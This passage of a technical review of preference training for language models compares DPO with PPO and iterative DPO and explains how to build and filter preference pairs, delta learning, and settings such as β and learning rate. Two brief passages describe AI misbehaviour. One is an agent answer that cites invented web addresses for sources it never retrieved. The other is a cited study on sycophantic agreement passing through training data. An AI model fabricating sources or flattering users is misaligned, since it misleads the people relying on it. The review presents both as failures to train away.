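| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. It was better at coding on every dataset. Its average advantage of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. Volunteers often preferred toxic answers in that dataset, and training on it reduced the original model's safety more with DPO than with PPO. On average, PPO also scored 1.3 points higher than DPO in reasoning but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

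A better reward model slightly widened PPO's lead over DPO. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO's average on UltraFeedback rose from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of better scores in grade-school mathematics. On a newer base model, Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the large reward model 65.8.

The choice of data had a much greater effect than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average varied by 6.3 points across the five datasets in the table, and by 9.5 points across the 14 that Ivison and colleagues tested with DPO alone. Developers should usually try to improve the data before the algorithm.

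*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a later generation of the Tülu models, instead reports a slightly lower average score for PPO than for DPO. The developers trained a reward model on one of their DPO mixtures and used the same prompts for PPO. They trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledge that more tuning or computation might have put PPO ahead. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many machine-hours.

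Settings can matter more than either of these gaps. In an earlier test on UltraFeedback, the SFT model scored 55.7, standard DPO 55.2, and PPO 54.5 or 55.5, depending mainly on β. A variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by answer length scored from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on β, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. A difference of about a point between DPO and PPO may therefore reflect which method received more tuning.

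### Fresh answers and iterative DPO

DPO and PPO differ in their loss, their use of a reward model and the origin of the answers they train on. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the answers' origin by using the IPO loss for both offline and online policies. An 11-billion-parameter model replaced human judges and relabelled four public preference datasets. The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. The online policies trained on their own fresh answers, judged throughout training by a preference model that had been trained on the same pairs. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

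At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were better than the offline policies' best on all four datasets. The gap, shown as curves rather than a single number, was widest for summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap.

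Better coverage did not explain most of the gap either. Tang and colleagues trained an offline policy on every pair that an online run had produced, but in shuffled order. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run. The shuffled pairs helped little on three of the datasets, though on Chatbot Arena the offline policy came close to the online one. Pairs of high-quality answers from a fully trained online policy did not help much, and larger policies narrowed the gap only slowly. Drawing at least one answer of each pair from the SFT model, the offline policy's starting point, did help.

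The experiments used small models and a simulated judge, and they tested IPO rather than DPO, although the researchers expect DPO to behave similarly. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so in practice the answers do not have to come from the exact current state of the policy.

Iterative DPO makes use of this tolerance. The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the current model, and a judge, a reward model or a test labels them. DPO then trains on the new pairs. The updated model generates the next batch of answers and often becomes the new reference model. If each round is a single batch of updates, the method is fully online. Longer rounds keep generation and training separate, which makes the software simpler than PPO's, and there is still no critic to train.

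Xu and colleagues included iterative DPO in their comparison. On SafeRLHF, its safety rate reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. The table shows their main results. The dialogue and safety results come from Llama-2-7B and the programming results from Code Llama 34B:

| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
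| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS programming, introductory problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS programming, competition problems | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests programming | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In dialogue, iterative DPO closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO, but its answers on SafeRLHF were unhelpful, though almost perfectly safe. In programming, the model performed worse after iterative DPO than it had after SFT, even though automatic tests provided almost perfect labels.

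The way the team built the programming pairs may be part of the reason. For APPS, they sampled five programs per problem and used the tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. On many problems, the model produced no correct program, so they used the dataset's solution as the chosen answer. This made the pairs partly off-policy on the problems where the model had most to learn. For CodeContests, they ran standard DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and the model ended up writing meaningless fragments of code. That run collapsed and scored zero, which is weak evidence of how well DPO can do with better settings.

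PPO also needed careful tuning. With small batches and a basic implementation, it cut the APPS introductory score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages (estimates of how much better an answer is than expected) brought the score back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised it to 44.4%. At 7 billion parameters, even the tuned version scored no better than SFT. A team without the time or experience to tune PPO could easily have reached the opposite conclusion about PPO and DPO.

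### DPO as a stage before reinforcement learning

By late 2024, some developers were using both DPO and PPO to train the same model. *Tulu 3* used DPO for general preferences and then PPO for tasks with answers that a program can check. This last stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has no reward model. An answer earns 10 points if it is correct and none otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts covered mathematics and instructions with precise constraints, such as a required length.

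Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI described in December 2025, also places DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning, using pairs that contrast a strong model's answers with a weak model's. This arrangement uses DPO to learn from judgments that no program could make, such as which explanation is clearer. It reserves reinforcement learning, which takes more compute because it samples and checks answers, for tasks where the checks are reliable.

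DPO could also make a later reinforcement learning stage harder, because that stage can reward a good answer only if the policy sometimes produces it. If DPO concentrated probability on a few types of answer, the policy might do better on average but produce fewer alternatives to reinforce.

Developers can test for this with reward@k, the average over prompts of the highest reward among k sampled answers:

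$$\text{reward@}k=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_k\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\max_{i\le k} r(x,y_i)\Big]$$

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one 0. A policy that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others has a reward@1 and a reward@8 of 0.5. A policy that solves each problem 30% of the time has a reward@1 of 0.3, but a reward@8 of 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. The second policy is a much better starting point for reinforcement learning, because it produces some correct answers to every problem. If DPO narrowed a policy in a harmful way, reward@1 would rise while reward@k fell at large k.

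Even if reward@k rose at every k, some doubt would remain, because it can rise while answers become more alike, as long as the best ones improve. To show that DPO is worth including in the pipeline, a developer would have to run the same reinforcement learning with and without it and compare the final models.

Benchmark scores for a finished model cannot replace that comparison. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models for legal, tax and journalistic work that Thomson Reuters developed with Imperial College London and other partners. The team started from the open models Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, updated all their weights and used an automatic search to set the data mixtures. The training stages ranged from correcting local errors to reinforcement learning on whole research tasks. The large model averaged 78.5 across all benchmarks, against 73.0 for the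 Qwen model it started from, but this gain reflects all the stages together.

### Choosing between the methods

DPO is best suited to a fixed set of human judgments on subjective qualities, such as tone or clarity. PPO would have to learn a reward model from the same judgments, and evidence from Ivison and colleagues suggests it would gain only about a point while using several times the computation. The answers in the data should resemble those of the starting model. If they don't, SFT on the chosen answers or a batch of new on-policy pairs is a sensible first step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that DPO can inherit biases from its dataset.

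PPO is worth considering when unlabelled prompts are available, because its reward model can score answers to prompts that no human has judged. Ivison and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 46% to 62%. With weaker reward models, PPO gained little from prompts unlike those the reward models had been trained on, so this advantage depends on having a good reward model.

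The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, and the model already solves some of the problems. DPO can also use checked answers, but the results are less dependable. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO configurations on simulated customer-service tasks, varying β, the learning rate and the number of training steps. One configuration improved results in the airline, retail and banking tasks. Another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and with a third, the model lost much of its earlier ability in the airline and retail tasks.

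Reinforcement learning is also better suited to tasks that require exploration. Standard DPO does not let the model try out ways of solving problems that are absent from the preference data. With iterative DPO, the model can discover new answers between rounds, and this method suits teams that have a reliable judge but cannot keep PPO stable.

On a small budget, DPO is usually the only realistic choice. The final DPO run for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and the 70-billion-parameter model took 19 hours on 64. But multi-stage training that includes reinforcement learning does not require the resources of the largest AI companies. Chen and colleagues never used more than 368 GPUs at once and estimate that the final training run for their large model cost less than $450,000, although the whole project, including staff and reusable research, cost about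 $40 million.

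## Building the preference pairs

To build preference pairs, a developer chooses prompts, collects several answers to each, has a judge score or rank them, and pairs a better answer with a worse one. The developer then filters out pairs that seem unlikely to help. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested these steps one at a time. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with standard DPO, usually on 30,000 pairs. The answers came from that model and other open models, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored them from 0 to 9.

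### Choosing the prompts

Prompts can come from real users, public datasets or documents. Chen and colleagues generated questions for Thomson from legal and other professional texts. A model first rejected passages that were superficial or just strings of citations. They then generated each question in one of nine styles, such as asking how the analysis would change if the facts were different. Each question had to contain all the facts needed to answer it, because the models that answered it never saw the document. The judge did see the document and could check the answers against it.

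He and colleagues selected prompts by how much the quality of the answers varied. They collected five answers to each prompt from different models and calculated the variance of the scores. Scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6 have a variance of about 1, while scores of 9, 8, 5, 3 and 2 have a variance of about 7. Prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less produced the best models, which led by 4.6 points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. These models also beat models trained on prompts that two AI judges had rated as high quality, by an average of 2.2 points. The researchers think that models learn finer distinctions from low-variance prompts because no answer is obviously bad.

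This selection method takes a lot of work, because the developer must generate and score answers to prompts that will be thrown away. It may also remove many mathematics and coding problems, which some models solve and others fail completely. Adding earlier conversation turns to the prompts helped only with second-turn questions on MT-Bench, a conversation test, and only by 0.7 points.

### On-policy and off-policy answers

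*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared on-policy and off-policy data using the same DPO loss, prompts and number of pairs. A reward model labelled the on-policy pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy data gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on AlpacaEval's mathematics questions and 7.0 points higher on its coding questions. Off-policy data gave a win rate 2.9 points higher on creative writing and 3.3 points higher on personal recommendations. AlpacaEval has only 805 questions in total, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

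Drawing answers from both origins with equal probability worked better than using either alone. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, adjusted for answer length, for two starting models and two preference datasets:

| Answers used for DPO | Tülu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 Instruct, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 Instruct, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
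| Off-policy | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| On-policy | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Equal mix | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

The mix also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks in all four cases, though by about a point or less. It also beat two methods that combined the data in more complicated ways.

He and colleagues reached a similar result by mixing sources within each pair. They paired one of the model's own answers with each of four answers from other models, and used the judge's scores to decide which answer in each pair was chosen. These mixed pairs beat pairs made only of other models' answers by 1.4 points and pairs made only of the model's own answers by 2.6.

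However, the benefit depends on both origins supplying both chosen and rejected answers. He and colleagues kept the half-and-half ratio but had one origin supply every chosen answer and the other every rejected answer. The ordinary mix averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the model's own answer was always the chosen one, and to 15.9 when it was always the rejected one. The starting model averaged 16.9, so always rejecting the model's own answers was slightly worse than not training.

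If one source always supplies the chosen answers and another the rejected ones, the policy can reduce the DPO loss by learning to recognise who wrote an answer, without learning what makes it better. If the rejected answers are always the policy's own, training also makes it less likely to produce the kind of text it normally writes. This mistake is easy to make because pairing an expert's answer with the model's own attempt seems the obvious way to teach it. Chen and colleagues used the model's own attempt as the rejected answer in only some of Thomson's general pairs. The chosen answer was the highest-ranked one from a pool of models. The rejected answer was either the second-best or the answer of the model in training, provided that answer ranked third or lower.

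### Labelling the answers

An automatic judge can be a reward model or a general language model that writes a score. He et al. compared a leading reward model with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The reward model did better on RewardBench (94.3 against 84.0), but training on Llama's labels produced a model that was 1.4 points better on average. A judge's benchmark score therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful its labels are for DPO.

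Simple instructions also worked best. Asking Llama to score each answer separately led to an average of 43.5, compared with 34.0 for the starting model. Asking it to compare two answers led to 41.5, and adding detailed criteria and written explanations lowered the average to 40.3. Scoring each answer once, using the most probable output, beat averaging five random samples by 1.9 points. He and colleagues report consistent results with another judge, Qwen2.5-72B, and prompts from UltraFeedback.

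These were general requests, for which the judge had no answer key. Chen and colleagues did use pairwise comparisons for Thomson's general pairs, but they gave the judge a reference answer and criteria for the subject. They also excluded answers from models in the judge's family, in case the judge favoured them. No judge eliminates wrong labels, and the effects of those labels on DPO are discussed later.

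### The delta learning hypothesis

The DPO gradient depends on the difference between two answers, so the chosen answer might be useful even if it is worse than what the model can already write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a large enough difference in quality can improve a model even when imitating the chosen answer would harm it.

In their simplest test, "quality" was the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 sections per answer. After SFT on answers with three sections, it averaged 4.4. After DPO with three-section answers chosen over two-section ones, it averaged 81.1, because it learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three sections left it at 6.1. DPO taught the model to follow the difference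 between the chosen and rejected answers, and the model went far beyond any example in the data. This is useful if the chosen answers reason more correctly, but DPO would reinforce a bad habit just as effectively.

The effect is smaller for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. In the run that improved the score, the chosen answers were all the model's own, an arrangement that worked poorly in the experiments by He and colleagues. The two Llama models may write similarly enough to limit the harm, but the gain was only 0.4 points, so there may still have been some.

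Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, with a simpler preference loss than DPO's. The student, the two teachers and the truth are all directions in a space with many dimensions. A model's accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the truth. Call this cosine α₀ for the student, α_c for the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and α_r for the one that supplies the rejected labels. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. Given enough dimensions, small steps and a suitable stopping point, the student very probably improves if

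$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,s$$

where s measures how far this difference points towards the student's existing errors. Suppose the cosines are 0.6 for the student and 0.3 and 0.1 for the teachers, so that the student is better than both. The left side is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, and the student improves as long as s is below about 0.21. Unrelated errors in many dimensions are almost at right angles, so s is usually close to zero. The condition can fail if the better teacher shares the student's mistakes and the worse one does not.

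### Delta learning in full training runs

The original Tülu 3 preference data used answers from strong models and labels from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from Qwen-2.5-3B and every rejected one from Qwen-2.5-1.5B, without using a judge to compare them. The Tülu 3 SFT model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. DPO raised this to 63.4 with the new pairs and 63.0 with the original ones. GPT-4o picked the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the new pairs, and DPO on the pairs relabelled by GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9.

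The team then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance improved as the average quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Gains were smaller when the chosen answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the model being trained. Once the chosen answers exceeded the level of the model being trained, further increases in their quality added little.

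A positive gap did not always help. Training the Tülu model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell during these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO suppressed good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than the Tülu model's own.

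*Olmo 3* (2025) applied the method to reasoning models. Qwen3-32B generated the chosen answers, including their reasoning, and Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected ones. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the score on every evaluation, but DPO on the pairs brought strong gains in mathematics and coding. *Olmo 3* suggests that the SFT data already contained better examples than Qwen3-32B's, so there was nothing left to gain from imitating Qwen3-32B.

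They also ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version had the best overall results on the benchmarks they tried. This is direct evidence for keeping DPO as a separate stage, but only for one model size and a limited set of tests.

Other teams can reuse the pairs, but they may need to change the training setup. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. After DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs, the model scored below its SFT checkpoint on downstream benchmarks. The developers traced the problem to mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the experts. The top expert changed for 54% of tokens with these mechanisms on and for 5% with them off. With them off, DPO improved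 the quality of answers and preserved reasoning. A bad result with delta learning data may therefore come mostly from the training setup.

### The limits of a single pair of generators

If one model writes every chosen answer and another every rejected one, any difference between their habits predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how strongly. Let p_c and p_r be the proportions of the two models' answers that have some irrelevant feature, such as a bulleted list. If the answers are independent, the accuracy of guessing the chosen one from that feature is

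$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the first model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two models does not help, because the difference in their habits stays the same. A low overall accuracy is not enough either, because one model may use more lists than the other in mathematics and fewer in creative writing. These differences cancel in the total but remain obvious within each subject.

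Curci and colleagues tested this with the preference data for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but regenerated the answers using one pair of models at a time. The original data raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, all improved on average with the original data. When Qwen3-4B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, half of these models got worse and the others improved much less or not at all.

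Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of cases. The OLMo pairs had almost no difference in length but still performed poorly, so the researchers examined formatting in answers to grade-school mathematics problems. A simple classifier that used only formatting ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and 100% of the time for another. During training, the implicit reward also ordered about 27% more of the single-generator pairs correctly than of the original pairs, without a matching improvement on benchmarks.

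Unlike the single pairs, the original data used a judge, and it also drew on more generators. To separate the two effects, Curci and colleagues divided nine generators into three tiers by benchmark performance and always treated the answer from the higher tier as the preferred one. Compared with the average single pair, this increased the gains of three of the four trained models, in the best case from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The fourth did not improve on average. All four remained well behind the results with judged data, so generator diversity is only part of the explanation.

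Curci and colleagues trained different models, so their experiments do not overturn the Tülu result. They tested the Olmo 3 pairing, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, but with reasoning turned off. Their results do show that success with one model and one pair of generators is a weak basis for a general rule. Using a single pair of generators is reasonable when judging is too expensive, but the developer should first check, separately for each subject, whether length and formatting predict the label.

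Generators can also pass on habits that a formatting check would not find. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that delta learning pairs with neutral content can still transfer a tendency to agree with users.

### Filtering by the gap in quality

Developers often discard pairs whose answers have similar scores, since a small gap may just be an error by the judge. In one study, He and colleagues found that gaps of 2 or 3 on their ten-point scale worked best. Training on pairs with a gap of 1 gave an average score 1.3 points lower, and training on pairs with a gap of 4 or more gave an average 5.4 points lower. The researchers think very large gaps make the comparison too easy. Among pairs with similar gaps, training on those whose chosen answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points higher than training on those whose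 chosen answer scored 6 or less.

That last result seems to conflict with delta learning, in which the quality of the chosen answer soon stops mattering. But the low-scoring answers may have been worse than the trained model's own, and Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters in that case. Filtering by score also changes which prompts are included, because a prompt that every model answers badly has no high-scoring pairs.

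Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue against discarding pairs with close scores. They first confirmed that such pairs are bad for DPO. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The larger the gap, the better the model did on AlpacaEval. This doesn't contradict He and colleagues' finding that very large gaps do harm, because the two studies used different rating scales and groups. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback had a gap below 1, so a large gap there may be moderate elsewhere.

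Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the clearer pairs, in order from the largest gap to the smallest. It then runs SFT on the chosen answers of the closest pairs. If two answers are both good, imitating one of them makes sense even when ranking them does not. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B with different cut-offs between the two losses:

| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
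|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| MixDPO, SFT below a gap of 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| MixDPO, SFT below a gap of 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 | – |
| MixDPO, SFT below a gap of 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | – |

Some of the gain comes from sorting the pairs. In a separate test, Pang and colleagues found that SFT on the close pairs also gave a better length-adjusted win rate than dropping them. But MixDPO did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, and raising the cut-off to 1.5 ruined the model. The evidence supports keeping a small number of close pairs for SFT if the developer has time to tune the cut-off, but it doesn't support leaving them in the DPO loss.

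A gap filter can also change the mixture without anyone intending it. Suppose coding and tone each supply half of the pairs, and the filter keeps 80% of the coding pairs but only 20% of the tone pairs, because judges see smaller differences there. Coding then makes up 80% of the remaining data. Developers should count the pairs from each source again after filtering, before setting any weights. Filters based on how similar two answers are, such as those using the CHES score, are instead meant to prevent likelihood displacement.

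### Pairs for a research agent

An agent makes a long series of decisions, so comparing two complete runs reveals little about which decision made one better. Chen and colleagues built Thomson's agent pairs from single decisions instead. Their research system has a planner that divides the question into tasks, a researcher that decides whether and how to search, a compaction step that summarises the documents, and a reporter that writes the final answer. In a typical run, the researcher makes about 17 calls to the model and the reporter makes one.

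The team recorded complete runs on questions written by experts. They then stopped at one call, gave several open models the same tools and the same history, called the prefix, and collected a continuation from each. Since both answers in a pair continue from the same prefix, earlier differences between runs cannot affect the comparison. The team selected pairs in three ways, depending on what they could measure at each step.

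They had no reliable automatic score for planning and research decisions, so they chose the continuation of a model that consistently did well on their research evaluation and rejected that of a weaker one. This applies delta learning to single decisions, and it carries the same risk that the policy learns the stronger model's style.

A simple rule covered a common failure in which the researcher answers from memory without searching. The rejected continuation gives a substantive answer with no tool call, and the chosen one makes at least one search. The rule rewards starting a search, regardless of its quality. A typical rejected answer contained seven invented web addresses. In one example, the task was to find Nordic leaders' statements on the future of the Arctic Council. The rejected answer cited Reuters articles with full web addresses, although the model had not retrieved anything,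 while the chosen continuation made three searches.

For summaries and final reports, a judge extracted the claims in each continuation and checked them against the sources in the prefix. The team paired the highest-scoring continuation with the lowest-scoring one and dropped pairs with a gap below 0.10, because a gap that small could be due to variation in the judge. In one pair, the models summarised an English practice note on McKenzie friends, who help people without lawyers in court. The rejected summary scored 0.71 and had two errors. It said the court could let McKenzie friends speak in "exceptional circumstances", a condition missing from the note, and it cited a case the note did not mention. The chosen summary scored 0.94. Most gaps were much smaller, with a median of 0.14.

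For the summaries, every model in the pool supplied both chosen and rejected answers, so a model's style was a less reliable clue to the label than in the planning pairs. After both stages of DPO, Thomson had a higher reward@k than before at every number of samples tested, on held-out tasks that included citation quality. These results showed no sign of harmful narrowing, but they also reflect the general preference data from the first stage, so they do not isolate the agent pairs' contribution.

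*Agentic-DPO* (2026) also compares actions from a shared state, but takes the rejected ones from the model being trained. At each step of an expert's run, the model proposes four actions. The method removes any that are equivalent to the expert's, such as the same tool call with its arguments in a different order, and uses a likely mistake from the rest as the rejected action. Without that check, DPO would push the model away from correct actions that differ from the expert's only in format. Every pair still has the expert's action as chosen and the model's as rejected, which was the most damaging arrangement in the chat experiments by He and colleagues. Anyone using this method should therefore compare the trained model with its starting checkpoint on ordinary tasks as well as agent tasks.

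## Setting up and monitoring a training run

For each preference pair, a DPO training step uses the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once, before training starts.

```
# once, before training
for each pair (x, y_w, y_l):
    ref_w = log π_ref(y_w | x)      # sum over answer tokens only
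    ref_l = log π_ref(y_l | x)

# one training step
draw a batch of pairs
for each pair in the batch:
    pol_w  = log π_θ(y_w | x)
    pol_l  = log π_θ(y_l | x)
    margin = β * ((pol_w - ref_w) - (pol_l - ref_l))
    loss   = -log σ(margin)
average the losses over the batch
compute the gradient with respect to θ
update θ at the current learning rate
```

Once the reference values are stored, the reference model no longer takes up GPU memory during training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) saved more memory by running the chosen and rejected answers through the policy separately, instead of joining them into one batch of twice the size as the usual code does. The training losses were nearly identical with and without these two changes.

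The loss on the first batch tests the code. The policy still equals the reference model, so the loss should be 0.693 for any value of β. If it is clearly different, then probably either the stored values were computed with a different prompt format or length limit, or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) is still on.

### β and the learning rate

The usual value of β for the standard loss is 0.1. *OLMo* (2024), on the Allen Institute's first OLMo model, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* both report it, and the *RLHF* manual for the Swift training library gives it as the default. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model, sometimes too far. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with β = 0.05 ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself, and the researchers raised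 β to 0.2 for that run. Their learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times the rate in the OLMo run, may also have contributed to the problem.

Lowering β does not always let the policy move further, because β also multiplies the gradient. With h again standing for the difference between the two log-ratios, the loss pushes on h with strength βσ(−βh), which is β/2 at the start of training. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, supposes that training effectively stops once this strength falls below some threshold τ. Solving for h gives the point where it stops:

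$$h^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right),\qquad \beta>2\tau$$

He estimates τ at about 0.0006 for one set of runs. With that value, the formula gives an h of 51 at β = 0.1, 275 at β = 0.01 and 424 at β = 0.002. Below β = 0.0012, the push is too weak from the start and the policy stays where it is. His experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model roughly followed this pattern. The KL divergence per token was 0.54 at β = 0.01, rose to 0.83 at β = 0.002 and was much lower at the smallest values of β.

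Those runs used plain gradient descent. Most DPO runs use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. This partly hides the effect, although Kruzhilov also found it with AdamW at very small β. At ordinary values such as 0.1, a larger β should still keep the policy closer to the reference model. If a run with a tiny β hardly changes the model, the remedy may be to raise β or the learning rate rather than lower β again.

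The learning rate sets the size of each update. If it is too low, the policy barely changes before the data run out, and if it is too high, the policy loses abilities it had after SFT. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a grid of learning rates and β values. For the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO with the best setting would beat DPO with the worst in about 84% of comparisons and the SFT model in about 73%. The worst settings left the model worse than the SFT model.

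Good settings did not transfer well between model sizes or datasets. The preferred learning rate generally fell as models grew, but not smoothly, and the best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of those compared for the 4-billion-parameter model. For the two largest models, the best of nine settings on Olmo 3's preference data was the worst on UltraFeedback.

This sensitivity is awkward for anyone comparing mixtures. Lambert and colleagues tried two mixtures on their 70-billion-parameter model at several learning rates. These are the average scores at the two rates they tried with both:

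| Preference mixture | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mixture | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Final mixture | 71.1 | 74.4 |

The earlier mixture scores 1.6 points higher than the final mixture at the higher learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, but 3.2 points lower at the lower rate. A team that tested both only at the higher rate would have kept the wrong mixture, so a fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate for each.

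### Passes, batch size, length and reference model

Early DPO runs often made two or three passes over the data. One pass is now common, because extra passes keep widening margins on pairs the model has already learned. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the checkpoint after the first pass generally had the best validation loss.

Larger batches give less noisy gradients but fewer updates. The 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model give about 2,120 updates at a batch size of 128, and would give four times as many at 32. If the learning rate stays the same, the policy will usually change less with the larger batch.

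Batch size also affects how regularly small sources appear. If a source makes up 5% of a randomly shuffled mixture, a batch of 8 has a 34% chance of containing any of its pairs, while a batch of 128 almost always contains some, with an average of 6.4. The source's total share is the same in both cases, but with small batches its influence is concentrated in fewer updates.

The maximum length limits memory use, which is high because every example has two answers. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an Italian model on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens but had to halve that limit for preference training. Sequences over the limit have to be cut or left out. Cutting removes the end of an answer, which in a mathematics problem may be the only wrong part. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes runs on OLMo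 2's preference data that kept only pairs with both sequences under 2,048 tokens. Leaving out long pairs avoids the misleading pairs that cutting can create, but, like filtering by quality gap, it can change the mixture because it shrinks any source with long answers.

The reference model is normally the checkpoint from which DPO starts. If it is a different model, the margins are not zero at the first step, and training pulls the policy towards a model it did not start from. Swift's manual recommends SFT on the preferred answers before DPO, but doing this with Olmo 3's delta learning pairs made the model worse.

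### Length-normalised DPO and SimPO

Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer, so a long answer can build up a large implicit reward from many small changes. Length-normalised DPO divides each sum by the number of tokens, written |y|:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

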